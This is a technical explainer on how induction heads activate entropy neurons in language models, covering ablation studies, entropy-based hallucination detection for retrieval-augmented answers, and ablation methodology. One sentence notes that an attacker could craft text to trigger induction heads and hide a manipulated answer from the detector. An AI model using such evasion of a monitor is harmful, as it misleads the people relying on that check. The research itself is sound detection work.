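This is surprising at first, because neuron 417 lowers confidence on ordinary text by suppressing common tokens. The researchers don't say why its effect changes on repeated text, but the model may already favour a rarer token that it is copying. Suppressing common tokens would then lower the probability of the alternatives.

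We can see this in the made-up language with three words, where "the", "boat" and "waxwing" have frequency entries of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Suppose the model is copying "waxwing" and gives it a probability of 80%, with 15% for "the" and 5% for "boat". Subtracting the frequency entries from the logits raises "waxwing" to 95%, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.23. If the model were copying "the" instead, the same subtraction would make it less confident. The explanation therefore works only if copied tokens are generally rarer than the alternatives. Splitting the results by the frequency of the copied token would test this.

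### Making the heads idle

The clipping experiments show that entropy neurons affect confidence on repeated text, but not whether induction heads activate these neurons. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated induction heads and recorded the neurons' activations.

They first scored the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,024 sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, and took the three with the highest induction scores: L5H1 and L5H5 in layer 5, and L6H9 in layer 6. L5H1's main features respond to long matches, while L5H5's features respond mainly to short ones.

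Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counts five induction heads in GPT-2, so Stolfo and colleagues left some intact even when they ablated all three of theirs. Using only the weights, Wang grouped heads by how well one head's output directions line up with another's input directions. All five induction heads fell into one group, along with heads of other kinds. Ablating that whole group removed 94.7% of the model's copying from context.

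They used BOS ablation, which imitates an idle head. BOS stands for "beginning of sequence". The ablation puts all of the head's attention on the first position, so its output changes as follows:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV} \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; x_1 W_{OV}$$

The head now writes the same vector at every position, whatever tokens have come before, so it can no longer carry information about which token to copy or whether anything has matched. This state also occurs often without ablation. On 1,000 sequences of ordinary web text, each of the three induction heads put more than 60% of its attention on the first token on average.

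For comparison, the researchers ablated control heads in the same way. They randomly chose six heads from layers 5 and 6 that also put more than 60% of their attention on the first token but had induction scores below 0.1. At most 21 of the 24 heads in these layers could qualify, since three are induction heads. The researchers ablated the six control heads one at a time, then in three pairs and three groups of three, to match the combinations of induction heads. The controls are in the same layers as the induction heads and are also idle on ordinary text, but the two sets may not be equally idle on repeated text, which affects how much an ablation removes.

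### One head matters most

The head ablations used one hundred passages of 100 tokens. During the repeat, the average activation of neuron 11.2378 was about 9, and ablating L5H1 reduced it to about 4. Ablating L5H5 or L6H9 alone made no substantial difference, but ablating either along with L5H1 seems to have reduced the activation further. Ablating all three brought it close to its level in the first copy. Ablating the control heads, singly or together, had little effect.

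The simplest reading is that L5H1 produces most of the effect, with some support from the other two heads. Removing a head can matter in combination with other removals but not by itself if a later component has a maximum response. Suppose L5H1 sends a signal of 3, L5H5 and L6H9 each send 1, and the component receiving them can't respond with more than 4. With all three heads active, the signal is 5 and the response is 4. Removing only L5H5 reduces the signal to 4, so the response stays at 4. Removing only L5H1 reduces both the signal and the response to 2, and removing either of the other heads as well then lowers the response by 1.

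In this example, removing L5H5 and L6H9 together would reduce the response from 4 to 3, even with L5H1 active. The published results cover the removal of L5H1 with L5H5, and of all three heads, but not of L5H5 and L6H9 alone. They therefore don't show whether removing the two weaker heads together would affect the response.

The researchers ran the same test on the other entropy neurons and found a significant effect on five of the six, all but 11.1611. Together with the clipping results, this gives the following picture:

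| Neuron | Activation during a long repeat | Effect on entropy | Activation when L5H1 is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2378 | rises strongly | raises it, by far the most | falls from about 9 to about 4 |
| 11.584 | rises | lowers it slightly | falls |
| 11.2123 | rises | lowers it slightly | falls |
| 11.2910 | rises | no notable effect reported | falls |
| 11.2870 | rises at the start, then falls | raises it | falls at the start, then rises |
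| 11.1611 | changes little | no notable effect reported | changes little |

The induction head L5H1 thus activates some neurons that raise the model's confidence and others that lower it. The largest single effect is a decrease in confidence.

L5H1 raises the activation of neuron 11.2870 on the first few tokens of the repeat and lowers it after that. Stolfo and colleagues connect this with the earlier finding that L5H1 specialises in long matches, and they suggest that the head's output confines 11.2870 to the start of a repeat. This would explain the later decrease well, since a head that detects long matches could turn off a neuron that is useful only for short ones. It fits the early increase less well, because only one or two tokens have matched by then and a head that responds to long matches should still be fairly inactive.

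These experiments measured the neurons' activations, not the confidence of the output. Ablating L5H1 makes 11.2378 less active, which should lower the output's entropy, but it also removes some support for the copied token, which usually raises it. The case study doesn't report which effect is larger, or how much of the restraint on confidence would remain if the heads were ablated and the neurons kept at their original activations.

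### What the heads pass on

An induction head's output on repeated text contains information about which token to copy. But an entropy neuron changes all the logits by the same factor, so it should need only a signal that the text is repeating, not the identity of the token. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suspected that induction heads also write a general signal that has the same form whatever token comes next.

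To separate the two kinds of information, they replaced each head's output in the second copy with its average output over the second copy. If $r_i$ is the vector that the head adds at position $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average, then

$$r_i = \bar{r} + (r_i - \bar{r})$$

The replacement keeps the first part and removes the second. For example, if a head writes only two numbers, (2, 1) when it copies "Holm" and (2, −1) when it copies "Berg", the average is (2, 0). This preserves the first number, which is the same in both cases, but removes the difference in the second that distinguishes the names. Any later component that uses only the first number will respond as before.

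Replacing the output of L5H1 with its average lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 only from about 9 to about 8, whereas BOS ablation lowered it to about 4. Using the average therefore restored about 80% of the activation that BOS ablation had removed. Replacing the outputs of two or all three induction heads with their averages also left the entropy neurons close to their original activations.

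This is fairly good evidence that most of the effect doesn't depend on which token the head is copying. It also helps separate the two ways an induction head could affect confidence. The average vector is the same at every position, so it can't raise the logit of the right token at each one, but it is enough to keep neuron 11.2378 active. In principle, one could remove a head's ability to raise the copied token's logit while keeping most of its influence on the neuron.

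The average may still contain some information about tokens. Common words make up a large share of web text, and so of what the head copies, so the average will lean towards them. The researchers don't report a version of this test with control heads or with averages from text that doesn't repeat.

### The signal is not enough by itself

If $\bar{r}$ means "text is repeating", adding it where nothing repeats should activate the entropy neurons. The researchers also put the averaged outputs into the first half of the sequence, where the tokens are new, and expected the activations to rise, but they hardly did.

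So the average is enough to keep the neurons active when text is repeating, but not enough to activate them when it isn't, which means something else must differ between the two situations. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that a later component responds only when it receives signals from both the induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token.

A single neuron can combine signals in this way. Suppose that each of the two signals is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that the neuron adds them, subtracts 1.5 and outputs the result if it is positive:

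| Induction signal | Duplicate-token signal | Sum minus 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second copy, both signals are present, and replacing the induction signal with its average changes little. In the first copy, the average supplies the induction signal, but the other signal is missing. Stolfo and colleagues offered this circuit as speculation and did not test it.

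The second signal could also come from the induction heads that weren't replaced. If GPT-2 Small has five induction heads, at least two kept their normal outputs throughout. Those heads would be active in the second copy and idle in the first, like the duplicate-token heads in the proposed circuit. Ablating the duplicate-token heads and the remaining induction heads separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

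### A direct contribution with the wrong sign

Six MLPs and 72 attention heads lie between L5H1 and the last-layer neurons it affects. The head could influence 11.2378 directly, by writing to the residual stream in a direction that the neuron reads, or indirectly, through other components.

To study the direct path, Stolfo and colleagues compared each sequence with a corrupted version in which 100 tokens of unrelated web text replaced the first copy. The last 100 tokens are identical in both versions and have the same amount of context, but they repeat earlier text only in the original. This avoids the problem with comparing the two copies to each other.

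They then calculated how much each earlier component contributed to the neuron's input. The method resembles direct logit attribution, with the neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ in place of a column of the output matrix. If component $k$ adds the vector $r_k$ and the LayerNorm divides by $s$, its direct contribution is

$$c_k = \frac{r_k \cdot w_{\text{in}}}{s}$$

The researchers averaged a component's effect on the neuron's activation over the last 100 tokens and took the difference between the original and the corrupted sequences. A large positive difference means the component pushes the activation up more when text repeats.

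The induction heads made a strong direct contribution to 11.2870, the neuron that is active at the start of a repeat, but not to the other five neurons. The strongest direct contributions came from L11H8, an attention head in the last layer, and from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10. L11H8 can affect the neurons even though it is in the same layer, because the attention heads in each layer write to the residual stream before the MLP reads it.

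In addition, the induction heads' direct contribution to neurons that become more active when text repeats was often negative, and repetition made it more negative. If this direct path were the only one, ablating the heads would make these neurons more active, but BOS ablation made them less active.

Both results can be true if L5H1's effect through other components opposes and outweighs its direct effect. Suppose L5H1 directly lowers a neuron's input by 1 but also causes a later MLP to raise it by 6. Ablating L5H1 removes both effects, which total +5, so the neuron's input falls by 5. An attribution that considers only the direct path would give −1.

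Stolfo and colleagues conclude that L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 may carry the signal from the induction heads to the entropy neurons. The attribution shows that these components increase the neurons' activation when text repeats, but they could be getting information about the repetition from somewhere other than the induction heads. One test would be to ablate L5H1 and measure whether the components' contributions to neuron 11.2378 fall. A second test would ablate L5H1 while holding the components' outputs at their original values. If they carry the signal, the neuron should stay active, or even become slightly more active because L5H1's negative direct contribution would be gone.

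## Answers drawn from supplied documents

In GPT-2 Small, the heads that copied repeated text also activated neurons that made the model less confident. The experiment used text that repeated word for word, which is rare in ordinary use. Models more often answer questions from a document, taking a name or a date from the text and putting the rest in their own words.

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. An answer is grounded if the documents support it, but the model can still write something they don't support, which researchers call a hallucination.

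Kuleshova and colleagues used tasks of this kind to test whether induction heads also excite entropy neurons when the copying is less exact. They had a practical reason. High entropy is a common warning sign of hallucination, so if correct copying also pushed entropy up, it would cause false alarms. They studied six open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Median answer length, by model |
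|---|---|---|
| CoQA | answer questions about a passage, in a conversation | 2 to 5 words |
| XSum | summarise a news article in one sentence | 33 to 55 words |
| CNN/DM | summarise a news article | 77 to 90 words |
| MS MARCO | write a long answer to a question | 93 to 168 words |

### Entropy as a warning sign

The usual measure of a warning sign is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen grounded one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MS MARCO, the highest entropy at any token of the answer had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.67. On CoQA, entropy corrected for answer length had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.83.

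The maximum is less reliable for long answers because a single point where several wordings would fit is enough to raise it, whatever the heads and neurons are doing.

Other papers disagree about how poorly entropy performs with supplied documents. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) criticizes uncertainty estimates in general. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that entropy was closely related to hallucination in 2,000 RAG answers from one benchmark. Of the answers with an entropy below 0.6, 94% were grounded, while 72% of those above 1.8 contained hallucinations. The paper's correlation of 0.85 probably describes groups of answers with similar entropy, since hallucination rates of 6% and 72% would normally give a lower correlation for single answers.

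Entropy sometimes works with supplied documents, so any explanation of its failures should allow for those cases.

### Idle heads and unsupported answers

Kuleshova and colleagues first tested whether induction heads are less active when a model hallucinates. They took the five heads with the highest induction scores in each model and averaged their SinkRates, which are high when a head's attention stays on a single position. Hallucinated answers had higher SinkRates in all four comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73.

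An AUROC of 0.7 means that the SinkRate puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. That is still a useful signal from five heads, and it fits the idea that a model copies less when it is making something up. But the correlation could arise even if the heads have no influence on what the model writes, because when the document doesn't contain the answer, the heads have nothing to copy and the model is more likely to hallucinate.

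The same holds for the first evidence about the neurons. The researchers took the 15 neurons with the lowest LogitVar in each model's last layer and recorded each one's highest activation during the answer. For most of these neurons, this peak was higher when SinkRate was lower, which is when the induction heads seemed more active.

Answer length could produce this pattern even if the heads and neurons were not linked. A copying head usually has a lower SinkRate on a longer answer, and a neuron's highest activation over three tokens is at least as high as its activation on the first. Longer answers would therefore tend to combine low SinkRates with high activations. Comparing answers of the same length would remove this problem. An ablation also avoids it because it compares each answer with itself.

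### Removing the heads from correct answers

For the ablations, Kuleshova and colleagues used CoQA and kept only correct answers with SinkRates in the lowest third, where the induction heads seemed most active. They replaced the outputs of the top five induction heads with their averages over a reference dataset and measured the loss and the entropy of the answer. For comparison, they did the same with five randomly chosen heads.

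In every model tested, ablating the induction heads raised both the loss and the entropy more than ablating random heads did, meaning that the correct answer became less probable and the model became less sure. Repeating the test in Llama-3.1-8B with the top one, two, four and six heads gave the same pattern. The percentage changes appear only in a plot, so the direction of the effect is easier to cite than its size.

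They then ran the same ablation and measured the entropy neurons instead of the output, taking the square root of the sum of the neurons' squared activations. In all three models in this test, the median change in this value was negative when they ablated the induction heads and close to zero when they ablated the random heads.

In a last experiment, they ablated the entropy neurons themselves by replacing their activations with their averages. Ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. Ablating 10 or 20 entropy neurons gave similar results in Llama-3.1-8B.

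Together, the three ablations give this picture:

| Component ablated | Effect on entropy neurons | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Top five induction heads | less active | rises |
| Five random heads | median change near zero | rises less than with induction heads |
| 30 entropy neurons | held at their averages | falls |
| 50 random neurons | not applicable | hardly changes |

### Opposite pushes from the same heads

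The rows for induction heads and entropy neurons seem to conflict. Ablating the induction heads raises entropy, even though it also makes the entropy neurons less active, which should lower entropy. The heads must therefore also lower entropy in some other way, and by more than they raise it through the neurons. They probably do this through copying itself, which raises the copied token's logit.

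We can put numbers on this with four possible tokens. Suppose the token that the document supports has a logit of 2 and the others have a logit of 0. The induction heads add 3 to the supported token, and they also activate neurons that multiply all logits by 0.8:

| | Supported token's logit | Its probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ablated | 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Heads copy, neurons don't respond | 5 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
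| Heads copy, neurons respond | 4 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

In this example, copying lowers the entropy by 0.80 and the neurons raise it by 0.14. The heads still make the model more confident, but less than they would without the neurons.

The GPT-2 case study did not settle which of the two effects is larger. Kuleshova and colleagues measured the entropy of the output as well as the neurons' activity, so their study is better evidence that induction heads raise confidence overall. They did not measure how much the neurons reduce this increase, which would require ablating the heads while holding the neurons at their original activations, the reverse of the middle row of the table.

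The net effect fits poorly with Kuleshova and colleagues' explanation of why entropy fails as a warning sign of hallucination. Grounded answers tend to have active induction heads, which lower entropy on balance. Taken alone, this should make grounded answers look more certain than hallucinated ones, as such a warning sign requires. The neurons would shrink this difference but not remove or reverse it. Kuleshova and colleagues claim only that the competing effects weaken the link between entropy and correctness, which is consistent with their results. Answers that can be worded in several ways and confident hallucinations could weaken the link at least as much.

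Ablating the entropy neurons could distinguish between these explanations. If the neurons cause many of the false alarms, plain entropy should separate hallucinated from grounded answers better after the ablation. Kuleshova and colleagues report that this ablation lowers entropy, but they don't report whether it improves entropy's AUROC.

### The choice of heads, neurons and answers

One weakness of the comparison is that Kuleshova and colleagues don't describe the random heads as matched to the induction heads by layer or activity. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, many of which may be nearly inactive on a given answer, and replacing an inactive head's output with its average changes little. The comparison therefore shows that the induction heads matter more than typical heads, but not that they matter because they copy. Replacing the outputs of five other heads that are just as active on the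 document might also raise the loss and make the entropy neurons less active.

The random neurons are a somewhat better comparison. There were 50 of them and only 30 entropy neurons, so the difference in number should have weakened the result. But random neurons differ from entropy neurons in more than LogitVar. Some may have small weights or hardly respond to the text, and some may raise entropy while others lower it, so their effects cancel.

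The entropy neurons were those with the lowest LogitVar, regardless of the size of their output weights. Choosing by LogitVar alone could include neurons that do very little, which would probably make the group's effect look smaller. The clear fall in entropy is therefore more convincing.

How the neurons act is less certain. The measure of their activity adds up squared activations, so it doesn't depend on which way their output vectors point. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 and output vectors of length 1, their combined activity is 5 whether the vectors point the same way or opposite ways. But they add a vector of length 7 to the residual stream in the first case and one of length 1 in the second. Lower activity after ablating the heads therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on confidence. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, Kuleshova and colleagues also did not freeze the divisor,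 so they inferred that the neurons act through the final normalisation from how they chose them.

The ablation method could make the link look weaker than it is. In GPT-2 Small, the most important induction head's average output on repeated text was enough to keep the strongest entropy neuron active. If the reference dataset for these larger models also contained a lot of copying, their neurons could stay fairly active too, and the measured drop would leave out part of what the heads contribute.

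The results apply to the correct answers in which the heads seemed most active, but SinkRate identifies these poorly on CoQA. When answers are this short, SinkRate depends heavily on length, so choosing the third with the lowest SinkRate probably selected longer answers as well as answers with more copying. This bias can't explain the effects, since every comparison uses the same answers before and after ablation, but the effects could be different for one-word answers.

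### Multiplying entropy by SinkRate

Kuleshova and colleagues turned their findings into a score for detecting hallucinations. It is simply the SinkRate of the induction heads multiplied by the entropy of the answer:

$$\text{INTRYGUE} = f(s_1, \dots, s_k) \cdot g(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the SinkRates of the $k$ top induction heads, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the entropies at the $n$ tokens of the answer. In the "mean" version, $f$ and $g$ are both averages. In the "min-max" version, $f$ is the lowest SinkRate and $g$ is the highest entropy. The SinkRate is low when the heads are active, so the score discounts the entropy then and leaves most of it when the heads are idle.

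Suppose a model gives two three-token answers, and we use two induction heads. The first answer is grounded, but the model hesitated over its wording at the second token. The second is a hallucination about which the model was fairly sure:

| | Grounded answer | Hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropies | 0.2, 1.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Average entropy | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Highest entropy | 1.3 | 0.7 |
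| SinkRates | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Mean score | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Min-max score | 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Entropy alone, averaged or at its highest, ranks the grounded answer as the more suspicious one. Both versions of the score reverse the order.

The score does little to detect hallucinations when the model is very confident in them. It multiplies the average entropy by the SinkRate, which is between 0 and 1, so it can't be higher than the entropy. If the average entropy is 0.05 and the SinkRate is 0.9, the score is 0.045, far below that of the grounded answer in the table.

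### Where the score helps

The combination usually does better than either of its parts. These are AUROCs for the lowest SinkRate, the highest entropy and the min-max score:

| Dataset | Model | SinkRate | Entropy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Llama-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| CoQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| CoQA | Gemma-3-4B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| MS MARCO | Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
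| MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The results varied by 0.02 to 0.07 between runs, so some of the gains are no larger than the random variation. On MS MARCO, the SinkRate does nearly as well without the entropy. On CoQA, most of the signal comes from the entropy, probably because the answers are too short for the SinkRate to mean much.

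The gains are smaller against stronger competitors. On CoQA, the mean version of the score had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 across six models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for length-corrected entropy. It was ahead by 0.05 on Llama-2-7B, and the two were within 0.01 of each other on the other five. On MS MARCO with Llama-2-13B, Lookback Lens, another detector that uses the model's internal state, scored 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the min-max version. Every method had trouble with the two summarisation datasets, where the min-max version scored about 0.60 to 0.73.

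The score does worse than entropy on yes-or-no questions, which make up 8% to 13% of the CoQA answers. In Llama-3.1-8B it wrongly flagged 43% of correct yes-or-no answers, while length-corrected entropy flagged 31%. In Mistral-7B the figures were 40% and 38%. This could be because such answers involve little copying, or because SinkRate is unreliable for very short answers.

Kuleshova and colleagues also looked at CoQA answers on which entropy and SinkRate disagreed. When entropy indicated a hallucination and SinkRate did not, entropy was right in only 8.1% of cases for Qwen3-8B. They think the likely cause is the induction heads' effect on entropy neurons. But only 14.6% of that model's answers were hallucinations, so flagging answers at random would also have been wrong most of the time.

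The labels add more noise. GPT-4o judged which CoQA and XSum answers were hallucinations. On a sample of 100 CoQA answers, three members of the research team agreed with each other about 81% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with them about as often. That comparison favors GPT-4o, because it used only the answers on which all three people agreed, which were presumably the clearer cases. When Gemini 3.1 Pro relabeled Gemma's CoQA answers, 9% of the labels changed, but the AUROCs hardly moved.

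A user also has to choose a version of the score, since the mean works better for short answers and min-max for long ones. A third version picks between them based on answer length. For Mistral-7B on MS MARCO, it reached 0.84, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 for the other two. Such a large gain is surprising for a rule that only switches between two scores. However, the mean and min-max scores are on different scales, so switching by length also shifts the scores of all long answers relative to short ones. If long answers in this dataset contain more or fewer hallucinations than short ones, part of the gain may come from length itself.

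Even a large improvement would be weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The logarithm of the score is

$$\ln(\text{SinkRate}) + \ln(\text{entropy})$$

so ranking answers by the score is the same as adding up two signals. Each of them is related to hallucination, and they measure different things, so one would expect the sum to do better than either alone. This would be true even if entropy neurons did not exist. The score also doesn't use the activations of any neuron, so it has no way to discount entropy more where the neurons are more active.

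*Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models* criticizes recent methods that read a model's internal state for focusing on a few layers, which misses how the influence of the supplied text builds up through the whole model. Measuring only five heads, chosen on random tokens, is an extreme case of this, and may leave out the heads that copy whole words or rephrase.

A low score also means only that the model seems to have used its documents, so the score will be low even if the model copies documents that are wrong. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a manipulated answer by writing text designed to activate induction heads. In *Beyond the Context Window*, 67% of the high-entropy failures that the researchers checked by hand came from retrieved text that was relevant to the question but contradicted the facts. Plain entropy had flagged those answers, but a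 score that discounts entropy when a model copies might have missed some of them.

### When the document contradicts the model

In most RAG tasks, the document and the model's stored knowledge support compatible answers. When they conflict, the model's answer depends on whether it copies from the document. *Context Copying Modulation* tests whether entropy neurons restrain copying during these conflicts by ablating the neurons and recording whether the answer changes.

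Each prompt contains a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model that relies on the context continues with "Italy", and one that relies on stored knowledge continues with "France". Any other answer, such as "Spain", counts as neither. The researchers built separate prompts for each of five models, using false answers that the model gave very low probability. The models always produced their top-ranked token rather than sampling.

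This test also uses repeated text, since everything except the answer occurs twice. It resembles the GPT-2 experiment more than the CoQA experiments, but the copied token now has a serious competitor.

The researchers selected neurons in the last layer with a low LogitVar and a high null-space fraction. They ignored weight norm because in Llama-3-8B, neurons that stood out on the other two measures had fairly small weights. They chose as few neurons as possible in each model, for example 12 of the 8,192 in Phi-1.5. They replaced these neurons' activations with their averages over all the prompts, then repeated this with 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

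Ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating most of the random sets did, but it rarely changed it at all:

| Model | Prompts whose source changed | Percentile among random sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 |

In Mistral and Pythia, between 7 and 9 of the 100 random sets had at least as large an effect, so the evidence for these two models is suggestive at best. The result also depends on the value that replaces the activations. When the median was used instead of the average, the change in Llama-3-8B fell to 0.1%, and 16 of the random sets did as well or better.

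The researchers conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, because most of the changes were towards the context. It matters where those changes started. The next table shows the share of answers of each kind that switched to the context, with the average for random sets in brackets:

| Model | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
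| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Some answers matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge. In four of the five models, ablating the entropy neurons turned such answers into copies of the context more often than ablating random neurons did, though in only 2% to 6% of cases. It switched answers from stored knowledge to the context more often than random ablation did only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral. In one such case, Phi-1.5 was given a prompt claiming that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. The model completed the prompt's second sentence with "English" before the ablation and with "Japanese" after it.

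The category "neither" can include correct answers, which may help the researchers' case. In one prompt, Llama-3-8B correctly completed a sentence about the capital of Harney County with "Burns", but this counted as neither because the answer on record as its stored knowledge was "Oregon". Some of the switches from neither to context may therefore be switches away from stored knowledge in a different wording.

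The choice of average may also hide some of what the neurons do. Every prompt contains a repetition, so the average probably includes much of the neurons' usual response to repeated text. The ablation would then remove only the differences between prompts. Using averages from text that doesn't repeat would be a stronger test of whether the neurons restrain copying.

### Changing the answer without reordering the tokens

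An entropy neuron is supposed to shrink all logits by the same factor, which leaves the top token in place. These models always chose the top token, so a perfect entropy neuron could not have changed any answer. At most 1% of answers changed, which is roughly what one would expect from neurons that hardly affect the ranking. Those changes must come from something other than uniform shrinking.

One possibility is that the selected neurons have a small direct effect on the logits. They write mostly, but not entirely, into the effective null space, which was defined more broadly here, with 40 dimensions in GPT-2 compared with the 12 that Stolfo and colleagues used. If "France" is ahead of "Italy" by 0.05, even a very small direct effect can reverse their order.

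In models with a full LayerNorm, there is another possibility. The LayerNorm's learned offset adds a fixed amount to each logit, which doesn't shrink with the rest. Suppose that the part that shrinks is 5.0 for "Italy" and 4.6 for "France", and that the offset adds 0.35 to "France":

| | Italy | France | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active (factor 0.8) | 4.00 | 3.68 + 0.35 = 4.03 | France |
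| Neuron ablated (factor 1) | 5.00 | 4.60 + 0.35 = 4.95 | Italy |

Ablating the neuron now changes the answer to the copied one, although the neuron does not promote either country over the other. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm, which has no such offset, so a direct effect on the logits more likely explains their changes. In both cases, the answer would change only if the top two candidates were nearly tied. The researchers could test this by comparing the gap between the top two tokens in prompts where the answer changed and prompts where it didn't.

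Uniformly shrinking the logits matters more when a system samples its answers at random, as chatbots often do. If the copied answer, "Italy", has a logit of 2 and "France" has a logit of 1, the model picks "Italy" 73% of the time. An active entropy neuron that multiplies both logits by 0.8 lowers this to 69%. If the logits are swapped, the same neuron raises the probability of "Italy" from 27% to 31%. The shrinking therefore makes copying less likely only when the copied answer already has the higher logit.

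## Choosing what to remove and which heads to compare

The evidence that induction heads activate entropy neurons comes from ablating the heads, both in GPT-2 Small and in the larger models that answered questions from documents. Any such experiment requires choosing what should replace the head's normal output and which other heads to ablate for comparison. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on vision models, notes that the outcome depends on such choices, which researchers often leave implicit.

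### One output vector, five replacements

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers. The first is larger when the head has found a match, and the second depends on which token it is copying:

| Situation | Head's output |
|---|---|
| Idle | (1, 0) |
| Copying "Holm" | (4, 3) |
| Copying "Berg" | (4, −3) |

On ordinary text, the head is idle 80% of the time and copies each name 10% of the time, so its average output is (1.6, 0). On repeated text it copies each name half the time, and the average is (4, 0). If we ablate the head while it is copying "Holm", its output changes from (4, 3) to one of these:

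| Ablation | New output | What is left | Does the head ever write this normally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | nothing | no |
| Mean over ordinary text | (1.6, 0) | the constant part and a weak match signal | no |
| Mean over repeated text | (4, 0) | the constant part and the full match signal | no |
| BOS | (1, 0) | the constant part | yes, whenever it is idle |
| Resampling from ordinary text | usually (1, 0), sometimes (4, 3) or (4, −3) | whatever the head wrote on another text | yes |

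Zero ablation removes the 1 that this head writes on every text. Later components developed with that constant in place, so removing it can disturb them even if the head has nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes this argument, and its results are consistent with it. When the researchers reduced a model to the parts needed for one task, they had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain performance. Wang uses mean ablation for the same reason.

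An average isn't a natural output either. The first number in the example head's output is 1 or 4, never 1.6. Resampling avoids this by using an output from a real text, but that output can contain the wrong information. If the head writes (4, −3) when "Holm" should come next, it promotes "Berg", which changes the model's confidence in a way that removing the head would not. BOS ablation puts the head in a state it is often in, but during training one induction head was rarely or never idle while several others were copying.

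*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes starting from a head's average output at each position and adjusting it to minimize the ablated model's loss. The remaining damage is roughly what no constant output could avoid.

The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by about 41% under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

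The choice of ablation matters especially for the link between induction heads and entropy neurons, because a mean taken over repeated text preserves the match signal. In GPT-2 Small, such a mean was enough to keep the strongest entropy neuron active. Wang also averages over repeated text when testing copying, so that ablation could stop the copying but leave the entropy neurons active. BOS ablation should affect both the copying and the entropy neurons.

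"Mean ablation" can also refer to different procedures. Wang averages a head's output over texts and positions, while "Optimal ablation for interpretability" keeps a separate average for each position. In the word-list experiments by Bajaj and colleagues, it means making the head attend equally to every token so far. The head then outputs a blend of the whole list, including a small amount of the word it should copy. This reduced copying less than removing the head's attention altogether did.

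### Ablating a mixture of heads by mistake

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes a coding error that prevents the code from ablating the intended head, whatever replacement is chosen. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the output projection matrix, which spreads each head's numbers over the whole residual stream. Ablating a head requires replacing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The faulty code zeroes 64 numbers afterwards, when every number is already a mixture of all 12 heads.

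A layer with two heads that each produce one number shows the difference. Suppose the first head produces 2 and the second produces 3, and the output projection turns them into their sum and their difference:

| Intervention | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Zero the first head before mixing | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Zero the first output after mixing | 0 | −1 |

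The last row shows what the layer would write if the first head produced −0.5 and the second produced 0.5, so the faulty ablation has changed both heads without removing either.

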